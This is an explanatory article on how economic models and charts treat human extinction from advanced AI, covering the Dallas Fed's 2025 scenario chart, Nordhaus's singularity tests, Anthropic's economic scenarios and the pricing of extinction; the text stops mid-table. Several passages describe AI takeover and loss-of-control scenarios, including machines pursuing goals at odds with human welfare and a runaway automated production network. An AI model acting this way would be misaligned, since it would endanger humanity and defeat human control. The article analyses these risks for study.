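# Human extinction scenarios in economic models and charts of advanced AI

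## The 2025 Dallas Fed chart and what each line says

Economists usually study artificial intelligence (AI) through its effects on output, wages and jobs. A smaller body of work covers what would happen to those quantities if advanced AI caused human extinction. Growth models represent this possibility as a chance of losing all future consumption, and charts show it as a line that drops to zero.

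*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* appeared on 24 June 2025 on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central banking system. Mark Wynne, a vice president and associate director of research at the bank, wrote it with Lillian Derr, a research analyst there. Their chart shows US gross domestic product (GDP) per capita from 1870 to 2024 and four possible continuations to 2050. GDP per capita is the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population, and economists use it as a rough measure of living standards.

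One short paragraph of the article discusses extinction. The rest covers how many firms use AI (most survey estimates fall between 10% and 50%), how much it helps individual workers, and whether it could speed up the discovery of new ideas. The authors' general outlook is moderate. Wynne and Derr had already looked at employment in *Will AI replace your job? Perhaps not in the next decade*.

### The lines one by one

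The historical line rises at about 1.9% a year. At that rate income doubles roughly every 37 years, and it grows about eighteenfold over the 154 years from 1870 to 2024. Wynne and Derr stress that the rise stayed steady through two world wars, the Great Depression and the Great Recession. It also stayed steady through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer, which people at the time thought at least as important as AI seems today. They name productivity growth as the main cause of the rise.

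An orange line extends this trend to 2050, representing the view that AI is the latest in a series of technologies that keep living standards rising at their usual pace. A green line just above it shows AI adding 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Wynne and Derr call this scenario "more reasonable" than the two extremes and estimate the resulting difference in 2050 at only a few thousand dollars per person.

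The other two lines depend on the idea of a technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes very fast. *Is This the Singularity?* traces the idea to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about technological change approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves and far surpass human ability. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years and thought it might even mean the physical extinction of humanity. Good's own hopes were conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The chart's two extreme lines correspond to this condition being met and not being met.

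The red line shows a scenario in which machines grow smarter at an increasing rate until they can produce everything and scarcity disappears. Richey's *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* gives the chart's label for this line as "Singularity: Benign". Huxiu's *这可能是预测历史上最像三体的一幅图了* (2026), a Chinese article whose title likens the chart to the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, describes the line as heading towards $500,000 per person. Getting there from $70,000 in 26 years would take average growth of just under 8% a year, about four times the historical rate. That is still less extreme than a singularity in growth theory, where output rises without limit in finite time. Growth at a constant percentage rate, however high, never does this, because the rate itself has to keep rising.

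The purple line, "Singularity: Extinction", falls to zero. In Wynne and Derr's account, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence in the near future, the machines become malevolent, and humanity eventually dies out. They note that this is a recurring theme in science fiction and that scientists in the field take it seriously enough to call for guidelines. Huxiu's article describes an AI that wrecks civilisation without malice, by pursuing an objective that departs from human welfare, which would produce the same line on the chart.

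According to Richey's description, both extreme lines leave the trend just after 2027. Wynne and Derr's article gives no equation for either curve and no argument for that date, and it labels both lines "hypothetical". They write that there is "little empirical evidence" that would lead them to put much weight on either limitless abundance or extinction. Readers can miss that this judgement covers both scenarios when the phrase appears beside the purple line alone. In the same sentence, Wynne and Derr acknowledge that economists have explored the implications of both.

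The article ends with the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and should not be attributed to the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System. According to a note dated 10 November 2025, a revision added three linked references to earlier work, which the note does not name.

### Rebuilding the two ordinary lines

Anyone can reconstruct the orange and green lines with a calculator. Growth of 1.9% a year from 2024 to 2050 multiplies income by 1.019^26, or about 1.63. Starting from a round $70,000 per person, income reaches about $114,000 in 2050.

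On the green line, growth is higher for ten years and then returns to 1.9%. Income ends up above the trend by a fixed percentage, because both lines grow at the same rate from then on. That percentage depends only on the ten years of faster growth, and accounts of the chart differ on how large the boost is. The article gives it as 0.3 points, which would take growth from 1.9% to 2.2%. Thornhill's *Financial Times* column, *Who's right about AI*, gives 2.1% growth for ten years. Richey and Huxiu both describe a boost of 0.2 points. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts growth at 2.1% but calls this a 0.3-point increase.

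Rounding could explain the gap, but only if the trend and the boost were both slightly smaller than their printed values, say 1.86% and 0.27 points. Any trend that rounds to 1.9% is at least 1.85%, so adding exactly 0.3 points would give at least 2.15%, which rounds to 2.2%. A change in hours worked could also explain it. Productivity is output per hour, so if people worked slightly fewer hours, a 0.3-point boost to productivity growth could raise growth in income per person by only 0.2 points. Wynne and Derr mention no such adjustment, and the mismatch remains unexplained.

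Whether growth is 2.1% or 2.2% makes little difference to the chart. Ten years of 2.1% growth leaves income in 2050 about 2.0% above trend, or roughly $2,300 per person. At 2.2%, the gap is about 3.0%, or $3,400. Moneywise's estimate of $2,900 falls between the two. All three figures fit the Dallas Fed's "few thousand dollars" and would be hard to tell apart on an axis tall enough for the red line.

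The choice of 0.3 matters much more than the stray tenth of a point. Wynne and Derr took the figure from economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. They report that the economists' estimates of the productivity boost range from 0.3 to 3.0 points a year over the decade after widespread adoption, with a median of 1.5, so the green line shows the bottom of the range. The calculation below adds each boost directly to income growth for ten years, again starting from $70,000.

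| Boost to annual growth for ten years | Income per person in 2050 | Above trend |
|---|---|---|
| None (orange line) | $114,000 | – |
| 0.2 points (2.1% in press accounts) | $116,500 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 points (Wynne and Derr's text) | $117,600 | 3.0% |
| 1.5 points (Goldman's middle figure) | $132,000 | 16% |
| 3.0 points (top of the range) | $153,000 | 34% |

If the green line had used Goldman's middle figure, it would have been about $18,000 above the trend in 2050, which most readers would call a large gap. So AI's ordinary effects look small partly because of the number chosen for the line.

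The range probably comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), a report to Goldman's clients which estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. A slide from Goldman Sachs (2023) shows nine variants of one calculation, with the boost running from 0.3 to 2.9 points depending on the assumptions. The lowest figure is for a variant called "Much Less Powerful AI". The 1.5 is the "Baseline", the result under the bank's preferred assumptions. The median of the nine is 1.3, not 1.5, and it would not measure probability because economists chose the variants by hand.

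Some evidence supports the cautious choice. Goldman Sachs separately forecasts a 0.4-point boost to US GDP growth by 2034, much closer to the green line than to 1.5. Even the green line assumes a gain that has yet to appear in the data. Moneywise reports that in March 2026 the bank's economist Ronnie Walker still found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI adoption and productivity.

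### Forecasts, scenarios and hazard rates

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability. A scenario describes one possible future without indicating how likely it is. A scenario's weight is the probability that someone gives it, explicitly or implicitly. Wynne and Derr call the lines on their chart "scenarios". They consider the green line more plausible than the two extremes but assign no probability to any of the lines. Thornhill's column describes the green line as their "central forecast", a stronger claim than they made.

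The probability assigned to the purple line is an extinction risk, the probability that every human dies. Existential risk is broader because it also includes futures where people survive but humanity permanently loses its prospects. An estimate of extinction risk must specify a period, since a 5% chance by 2050 calls for a very different response than a 5% chance over the next thousand years.

Economists often handle the time element with a hazard rate: the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is *h* and stays constant, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The probability that the event happens at some point in the period is whatever remains:

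probability within *T* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of surviving the chart's 26 years is 0.99 to the power of 26, or about 77%, so the risk of extinction by 2050 is about 23%. This is lower than the 26% you get by adding up the yearly rates, because each year's risk applies only if people have survived until then. At 0.1% a year, the risk by 2050 is about 2.6%. Conversely, a 5% risk by 2050 implies a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year, if the risk is spread evenly.

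The risk from AI is probably not spread evenly over the years. In the scenario behind the purple line, the danger arrives when machines reach a particular level of ability, so the hazard rate might be close to zero for some years, rise sharply, and fall again if people learned to control the technology. Multiplying the survival chances of the individual years extends the formula to this case. The purple line traces a single future in which extinction happens, on a date that had to be chosen to draw the line. It therefore doesn't show the hazard rate, which describes the chances across all possible futures.

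### How the chart spread

The chart reached a large audience in late 2025 and another in spring 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared it, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a client note around it, according to Moneywise. Thornhill opened his column by observing that central banks rarely model human extinction. In June 2026, Huxiu's article credited the *Financial Times* with making the chart go viral. A month later, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *AI's productivity gains are years away* that Reid was still citing the chart's three outcomes.

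Later accounts of the chart left out some of its caveats. Rogelberg's article calls the chart "data", although nothing after 2024 is data. Several accounts attribute it to the Dallas Fed or simply to "the Fed", despite the disclaimer. Richey, a political scientist, objected that the extreme lines were stories with no model behind them, and took their inclusion as a sign that the central bank had come to share the AI industry's enthusiasm.

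These reactions combine three disagreements, and settling one leaves the others open. The first, which Richey raises, is whether the line belongs on the chart at all. Someone could think extinction extremely unlikely and still want it shown. The second is what the line measures. GDP per capita is undefined when the population is zero, so drawing the line down to zero is a choice that needs its own defence. The third is how much weight the scenario deserves. "Not much" could mean one chance in twenty or one in a million, and a reader who knows only that the authors are unimpressed by the evidence cannot tell which. The line would look the same at either probability, so people who see the chart without the article cannot tell how likely the scenario is meant to be.

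## Choosing which scenarios to include

A chart has room for only a few futures. An economist can defend including a scenario on four grounds: a model generates it from stated assumptions, past data point towards it, people who know the technology take it seriously, or the stakes are so high that someone ought to plan for it even if it is unlikely. These grounds support different claims. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, but testing those assumptions requires data. High stakes are a reason to prepare for an outcome but aren't evidence that it will happen.

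Wynne and Derr concede that data don't justify including either of their extreme lines, the red line (limitless abundance) and the purple line (extinction), so they rely on the other grounds. Those grounds support one line better than the other.

### How growth theory produces a singularity

In most growth models, people get richer in the long run because researchers keep finding ideas that raise output, and population limits the number of researchers. Machines that could do research would remove that limit. Their ideas would raise output, and part of the extra output would pay for more of these machines.

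The Yale economist William Nordhaus wrote down a simple version of this loop. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, lets output equal the level of technology, *A*, times the amount of labour, *L*, and assumes that a fixed share *λ* of output goes into research. Technology then grows at the rate

growth rate of *A* = *λ*^*β* × *A*^(*β* − 1) × *L*^*β*

where *β* says how strongly new ideas respond to research spending. If *β* is 2, for example, doubling the spending quadruples the flow of ideas. Suppose that labour stays constant. With *β* equal to 1, technology grows at a steady percentage rate, and below 1 its growth slows down. Above 1, every advance in technology raises the growth rate itself, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. That date lies 1/((*β* − 1) × *g*) years ahead, where *g* is today's growth rate.

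Using the Dallas chart's numbers in this formula, with *β* at 2 and growth starting at 1.9% in 2024, puts the singularity about 53 years later, in the late 2070s. By 2050, growth has reached only 3.8% a year and income is about $138,000 per person, while the red line is heading for $500,000. To produce the red line, the loop would also need something to speed it up abruptly in the late 2020s, and nothing in the model would cause that.

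Nordhaus points out that the loop needs the unattractive assumption that research does not run into diminishing returns. He puts more weight on another route, in which information replaces ordinary inputs. Computing has become cheaper very quickly, but people still need food, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. Whether growth speeds up therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms or consumers switch from one thing to another as relative prices change. If the elasticity between information and everything else is above 1, spending shifts towards the part of the economy that improves fastest, and growth rises. If it is below 1, the slow parts take a growing share of spending, and better computers eventually stop mattering for growth. Easy substitution by consumers can raise growth, but unbounded growth requires an elasticity above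 1 in production.

In one of his simulations, labour stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes, because capital slowly replaces labour. A process like this should be visible in economic statistics long before it becomes dramatic.

### What Nordhaus found in the data

On the demand side, Nordhaus looked for those signs by comparing US prices and spending across 89 categories of consumption since 1929. If consumers readily switched to whatever became cheaper, the categories with falling prices should have gained a larger share of spending. Instead, spending generally shifted towards the categories where productivity grows slowly.

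The final article, Nordhaus (2021), also reports six tests on the production side. If a singularity were approaching, productivity and wage growth should be accelerating, but both were slowing. The ratio of capital to output should be rising and capital goods should be getting cheaper at an increasing rate, but the ratio had drifted down and the price decline was not speeding up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, as predicted, but so slowly that they would need about a century to get near a singularity. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an early draft, likewise counts four of the six predictions as failures with the wrong sign. A forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, gives the overall result as no singularity before 2100.

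These results weigh heavily against a singularity having already been under way when Nordhaus collected his data, in the years before large language models. They are weaker evidence against a sudden break, because his tests were designed to detect a smooth build-up. If machines took over research within a few years, the earlier statistics could look ordinary. One of the favourable trends has continued, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that US workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. The new low is weak evidence for a singularity, since that share had been falling for decades before AI could have affected it.

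People who expect explosive growth prefer to look at a longer period of history. Vox's *How AI could explode the economy* describes work by David Roodman, who studied world output back to 10,000 BCE and found that growth rates have risen over time. Extending that pattern gives something like the red line. Roodman urged caution, and the steady US series on the Dallas chart shows no such rise. The red line therefore rests on a respectable model and a contested reading of very old data.

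### Why growth theory does not produce extinction

In a standard growth model, population is an input set by the economist. It can grow, stay constant or shrink, but the equations include no way for machines to kill people. Nordhaus describes the singularity as the point at which humans become economically superfluous. Output in such a model keeps rising without them, so even its most extreme version contains no collapse.

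Growth theory comes closest to an extinction scenario through wages. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed that if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, and machines learn to do all of them, wages collapse. Time's *The Economist Breaking Ranks to Warn of Threats From AI* concludes that anyone without a share in what AI systems produce would be left to starve. This is a real economic mechanism that could be deadly for some people, but it stops short of extinction because the owners of the machines stay rich and governments could tax them.

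The mechanism behind the purple line, a machine pursuing a goal at odds with human welfare, comes from computer science. Economists who study this danger assign it a probability in a growth model. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan 2026) surveys the economics of AI and treats this work as separate from the models of AI and growth. The growth models derive their paths from assumptions about tasks, ideas and capital, while the risk models assume a probability of disaster and derive how people should respond.

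The purple line fails on the first ground, at least as far as economic models go, and no past case supports it on the second. The reasons to include it are expert concern and the stakes.

The red line also depends on expert opinion, which makes it hard to accept that line while dismissing experts' concern about extinction. Korinek told Time that he was no technology expert and took his technological assumptions from people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A reader who accepts the laboratories' views on how capable machines will become needs a reason to ignore their staff's views on how dangerous the machines could be. One possible reason is that engineers can judge a machine's abilities better than its effects on the world, but this would also weaken their growth forecasts, because growth is one of those effects.

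High stakes alone don't seem to be enough reason to include a scenario. An asteroid or a nuclear war could also send the line to zero, and nobody asks the Dallas Fed to chart those. But the Dallas chart is about AI, and the harm in the purple scenario comes from the same technology as the gains on the red line. Showing only the gains would be like listing a drug's benefits and leaving out a rare fatal reaction. This justifies mentioning the scenario, though a line on an income chart may not be the best way to do it.

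### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Other economists have chosen differently. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat the economy as a large collection of tasks and ask how many AI could affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises their productivity. They also set how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them, how many new tasks appear for people to do, and how hard it is for displaced workers to find other jobs.

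Multiplying the first two quantities gives the share of all tasks for which people use AI. In the extreme scenario, AI could affect half of all tasks and people use it for 60% of those, or 30% of all tasks. It more than doubles productivity on these tasks.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI touches | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above a path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
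| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The last column shows faster growth than the Dallas chart's red line. If growth stayed at the extreme scenario's 2030 rate until 2050, which Korinek and colleagues do not suggest, US income would reach roughly $2 million per person, about four times the red line's value.

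Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot produce a singularity. Almost all of the extra growth comes from automating existing work. Research speeds up only a little, because it still depends on physical tasks that AI cannot do and because ideas become harder to find. The estimate they use implies that each time productivity doubles, it takes nearly nine times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. They regard this as a lower bound, since the model leaves out some feedback between research and automation.

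None of the three scenarios includes a catastrophe. The paper lists catastrophe among the forces that the model omits, along with politics, business cycles and financial disruption, and says any of these could matter in any of the scenarios. The only reason it gives for the omission is that every model simplifies. It is more specific about robotics, giving the lack of rapid progress in robots as the main reason for stopping at 2030. The interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, also lists "possible catastrophic risks" among its omissions.

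Charles Jones, the second author, had published a model of the trade-off between AI-driven growth and existential risk in 2024, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the omission. More likely, extinction was left out because it didn't fit the framework, which uses measurable inputs such as the share of firms using AI and is meant to let people trace their disagreements back to those inputs. An extinction scenario would have needed an extra assumption unconnected to the rest. This is a sensible reason for a labour-market model to leave out catastrophe, but readers had cause to notice the gap. Axios pointed it out and mentioned that three Anthropic researchers had warned of an existential threat to humanity the night before its article appeared.

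### A sceptical baseline

Some of the economists who reviewed the Anthropic scenarios thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment. One reviewer, Ben Moll, set out his own view of explosive growth in the same month, in a paper with Imas. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) responds to AI insiders' predictions in general and mentions the Anthropic model only in passing, but it bears directly on the model's last column. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline.

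They agree that even a textbook growth model can produce an explosion if machines replace labour and remove it as a bottleneck, but they object that five assumptions must all hold. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to personal services, land and other things that stay scarce. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value. And AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technological progress itself accelerates sharply. The second assumption is close to Nordhaus's question about substitution, and his consumption data are evidence against that assumption.

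Moll and Imas also suggest choosing a level of income first, then working out the growth rate it requires. Doubling income in 15 years sounds like an enormous change but takes growth of only 4.7% a year. A tenfold increase takes 16.6%. They say they are not making a forecast, though they have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a much weaker claim than their baseline, since they would still win it if growth reached 12%, which would refute the baseline.

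Even the growth these sceptics consider reasonable would stand out on the Dallas chart. If income per person grew by 4.5% a year for 15 years from 2024 and then returned to 1.9%, it would reach about $167,000 in 2050, nearly 50% above the trend.

### A chart that includes an extinction path

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) made a chart much closer to the Dallas Fed's. They criticize economic growth as a policy goal and argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to growth is more likely to endanger people. Their chart shows world GDP per capita to 2050, with a trend of 2.07% a year and five alternatives, each derived from a different publication.

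Unlike Wynne and Derr, they explain how they built every line. The results in the last column below come from compounding their stated growth rates.

| Path | Growth in income per person | Income in 2050 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% a year | 1.7 |
| Modest growth | 2.19% from 2026 | 1.75 |
| Widespread adoption | 2.74% for ten years, then trend | 1.8 |
| Baseline AGI | rises steadily to 18% by 2045 | about 16 |
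| Intelligence explosion | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year | about 500 |
| Human extinction | as Baseline AGI to 2030, then collapse | 0 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. The Baseline AGI path comes from Korinek and Suh's work, so the first part of an extinction line comes indirectly from an economist whose own scenarios leave out catastrophe.

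The rest of that line has less support. O'Neill and colleagues cite the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. They base the economic path on one sentence from a 2021 discussion, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year until everybody suddenly dropped dead. This is consistent with the Baseline AGI path, where growth reaches 5 or 6% in 2030. World income per person is then about a quarter higher than in 2024, and it falls to zero in 2031.

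The quotation contains no date, and the table summarising the sources gives the timing only as "very fast once it starts". O'Neill and colleagues chose 2031 themselves. They use the scenario to show how widely views differ and attach no probability to it. Documenting the line in this way lets readers see its weakness, which is that it adds one writer's expectation to someone else's growth model. It also shows that, on this account, the economy does unusually well right up to the end, which readers cannot see in the Dallas chart.

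### What the Dallas chart leaves out

Compared with these other sets of scenarios, the Dallas chart has a large gap between its green and red lines. Goldman Sachs's preferred boost would give $132,000 per person in 2050, and the path based on Moll and Imas would give $167,000. Much of the serious disagreement among economists falls inside the gap, so readers see a choice between almost no change and extraordinary growth.

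The same Goldman report corresponds to a different line in each set. Wynne and Derr took the lowest number in its range, 0.3 points. O'Neill and colleagues used its estimate of a 7% gain in global GDP, or just under 0.7 points a year for a decade. Korinek and colleagues treat its 1.5 points as comparable to their substantial scenario, the middle one. All three choices are defensible, but one makes AI look barely noticeable and another makes it look more important than the internet.

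The Dallas chart also has nothing between the trend and extinction. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, whose client note helped to spread the chart, proposed a scenario in which the AI boom fails. The data support including this scenario more than either extreme line, because investors have overpaid for new technologies before. It would also be further from the trend than the green line. A lasting loss of 5%, for example, would leave income in 2050 about $5,700 below trend, while the green line is only $3,400 above it. O'Neill and colleagues also omit this case, as do the Anthropic scenarios, which exclude recessions and financial turmoil.

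### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers argued about the same choices for more than twenty years. Their experience is the best available evidence of what happens when experts publish extreme scenarios without probabilities. AI researchers have already used their methods as a model. For example, CFG, a European think tank, lists the climate pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) among the inspirations for its AI scenarios.

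In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it combined a selection of them with climate models and reported that the world could warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that governments needed to know how likely dangerous warming was in order to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and that if the experts did not tell them, they would make worse guesses of their own. Such guesses can differ widely. Someone who considered every temperature in the range equally likely would put the chance of more than 5°C at 18%, while someone who thought the middle of the range most likely, with the odds falling evenly towards both ends, would put it at 7%.

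Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* a few weeks later. They argued that natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated observations, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on what people decide to do, and people may decide differently because they have seen the scenarios. In their view, assigning probabilities to the scenarios would make expert opinion look more precise than it is, and could lead governments to ignore futures that still deserved attention.

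The IPCC largely followed Grübler and Nakicenovic's approach, and the result was largely what Schneider had predicted. In 2011 researchers published a new set of four pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. Its developers took it from the upper end of the published range for a world without climate policy. Over the next decade, many scientific papers and news reports described it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing changed.

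Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should keep studying high-end climate risks but stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The worst-case pathway, RCP8.5, implied about 5°C of warming and a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, while existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, noting that total emissions between 2005 and 2020 had matched it to within 1%. This showed that RCP8.5 was still a fair description of the recent past, but it did not address the argument about coal use late in the century.

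By 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, although it kept a similar pathway in its main set. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues left out any pathway that high when they designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They consider its emissions implausible given the fall in the cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Experts thus stated a likelihood about two decades after Schneider had asked for one. Grübler and Nakicenovic also had a point, because the pathway became less likely partly through choices people made in the meantime.

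### What each side would do with the purple line

Schneider's position implies that nobody should draw an extinction line without giving a probability and a time period, though a rough range such as "between 0.1% and 10% by 2050" is enough. An author who cannot defend any range should leave the line out, because readers will otherwise supply their own number.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's position would allow an extinction line without a probability if its label stated the condition it depends on, for instance that machines surpass people before anyone has learned to control them. Their rule also forbids calling any other line central or more reasonable, since those words imply that it is more likely. The Anthropic scenarios come close to meeting this rule. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities, and according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026)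 they do not say which outcome is likelier. Their co-author Peter McCrory told Axios that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize", which is the argument Grübler and Nakicenovic made about emissions.

Hausfather and Peters would accept an extreme line for testing plans if the chart also included a credible middle case and a written statement of how likely the extreme is. Wynne and Derr only partly met these conditions, because they put their caveat in the article and not on the chart.

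The climate precedent fits the purple line imperfectly. RCP8.5 came with a detailed account of population, energy and coal use, which critics could compare with events year by year until the pathway lost credibility. The purple line has no such account, so critics have much less to check against new data. This strengthens Grübler and Nakicenovic's doubts about assigning it a probability, and makes an unlabelled line more likely to mislead for a long time.

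## Measuring extinction in economic units

If everyone died and production stopped, GDP per capita would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Wynne and Derr's purple line ends at zero dollars because they chose to draw it that way.

Income per person at extinction can't be determined simply by considering smaller and smaller populations, because the result depends on how output changes as population falls. If output falls in proportion to population, income per person stays at $70,000 until the last survivor dies. In a textbook production function, where capital earns a third of income and survives the disaster intact, the survivors get richer because each has more land and machinery to work with. Halving the population raises income per person by 26%. If one person in a thousand survives, income per person is ten times higher. No real economy could run with so few people, but in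 the equation income per person rises towards infinity as the population approaches zero.

If machines kept producing after human extinction, output per person would be undefined, because it would be a positive number divided by zero. It is doubtful that this output would count as GDP, since GDP values goods and services at the prices that households, firms and governments pay for them. A chart of physical output, such as steel or electricity, could keep rising through the year the last person died.

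The documentation for O'Neill and colleagues' extinction line shows a small sign of this problem. In the text, income falls to zero, but the summary table lists a growth rate of −99.9%, which would leave one dollar in every thousand.

### What GDP can and cannot record

GDP might also show no sign of approaching extinction. That extinction line is based on a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted 5% growth until everyone dies. He was correcting a description of his position in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. One writer's prediction is little evidence of how likely such a sudden end is, but if it is possible at all, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence of safety.

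GDP is much better suited to measuring disasters that leave survivors than to measuring extinction. World output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932, and economists can apply that percentage to other cases. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies it to a scenario in which people shut down a runaway network of automated production and endure decades of hardship as a result. Based on today's world GDP of $111.3 trillion, the report estimates a loss of $16.7 trillion and describes this as conservative. A slow decline, with factories closing and harvests failing over many years, would also appear in the statistics while people still had time to respond.

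GDP per capita does not count deaths. The influenza of 1918–19 killed 3 to 5% of people in the developed world, according to *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, a draft by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck. In the textbook production function, losing 4% of the population raises income per person by a little over 1%. The draft explains that this gain is misleading because lower consumption takes away a small part of a person's welfare, while death takes away all of it. A later version, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), converts deaths into the fall in consumption that would be equally bad, which requires putting a value on a life.

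### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, estimated the cost of human extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He wanted to know whether people were spending enough to guard against a 10-kilometre asteroid. According to *The Big One*, a review of the book by Parson (2007), Posner started with six billion deaths, doubled that number to account for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion.

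Posner's $50,000 per life is far below the usual estimates of a few million dollars in rich countries. He accepted those estimates but divided them by a hundred wherever the chance of death was below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. People often overestimate small risks when the danger is unfamiliar or dreaded, and consistent models of choice give a constant value of life for all risks below about one in a thousand.

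The discount also produces an absurd ranking, in which killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing everyone. Posner valued each life at $2 million for a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, because the probability of such an impact would be greater than one in a million. This brought the total cost to $3,000 trillion.

Posner's low figure was good enough for his purpose. He divided the $4 million then spent each year on the asteroid threat by the $600 trillion loss to find the annual probability of impact at which that spending would be about right. The answer was roughly one in 100 million, close to actual estimates for an asteroid of that size. A higher value of life could only have strengthened the case for spending more. A money value for extinction can be useful in rough checks like this, where only the order of magnitude matters.

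### Averaging lives with possessions

Stix and colleagues applied Posner's total for asteroids to AI. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios of people losing control of AI that were concrete enough to price, four of which end in extinction. For those four, they averaged Posner's $600 trillion with the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, to get $543.5 trillion.

Posner's $50,000 figure doesn't suit this use. He meant it only for dangers less likely than one in a million, and he had set aside hostile superintelligent machines because he thought they needed decades of further science. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely extinction is, so they have no basis for applying the discount. They also don't update the total for changes in population and prices since 2004.

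World wealth, at $487 trillion, is a flawed measure for a different reason. It counts what houses, land, shares and other possessions are worth to potential buyers, who expect to live in the houses and spend the dividends. Extinction would leave no buyers, so the market value of everything would disappear even if every building were still standing, but it would also leave no owners to be poorer. The figure excludes the lives themselves and all the wages people would have earned. It equals only 4.4 years of world output, which is strangely small for a measure of losing all future output.

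The average therefore combines a reduced value for lives with a value for possessions. The two values measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence. If both losses matter, there is more reason to add the two values than to average them, though adding them risks counting the enjoyment of possessions twice.

Stix and colleagues use the money values to score the severity of their scenarios from 0 to 100. Because the costs vary so widely, the scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in cost adds the same number of points. Their formula gives the $16.7 trillion depression a score of 90 and extinction a score of 100. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. The scale is useful for sorting blackouts, pandemics and depressions by size, but it puts only ten points between a severe depression and human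 extinction.

### Multiplying the value of a statistical life

The US federal government generally values preventing one death at $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, explains that it comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million and on average prevent one death.

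Multiplying $10 million by roughly 340 million Americans gives $3,400 trillion. The table compares this with the other totals, using current world output of $111.3 trillion and US output of $29.18 trillion.

| Price put on extinction | Total | Years of current output |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $487 trillion | 4.4 (world) |
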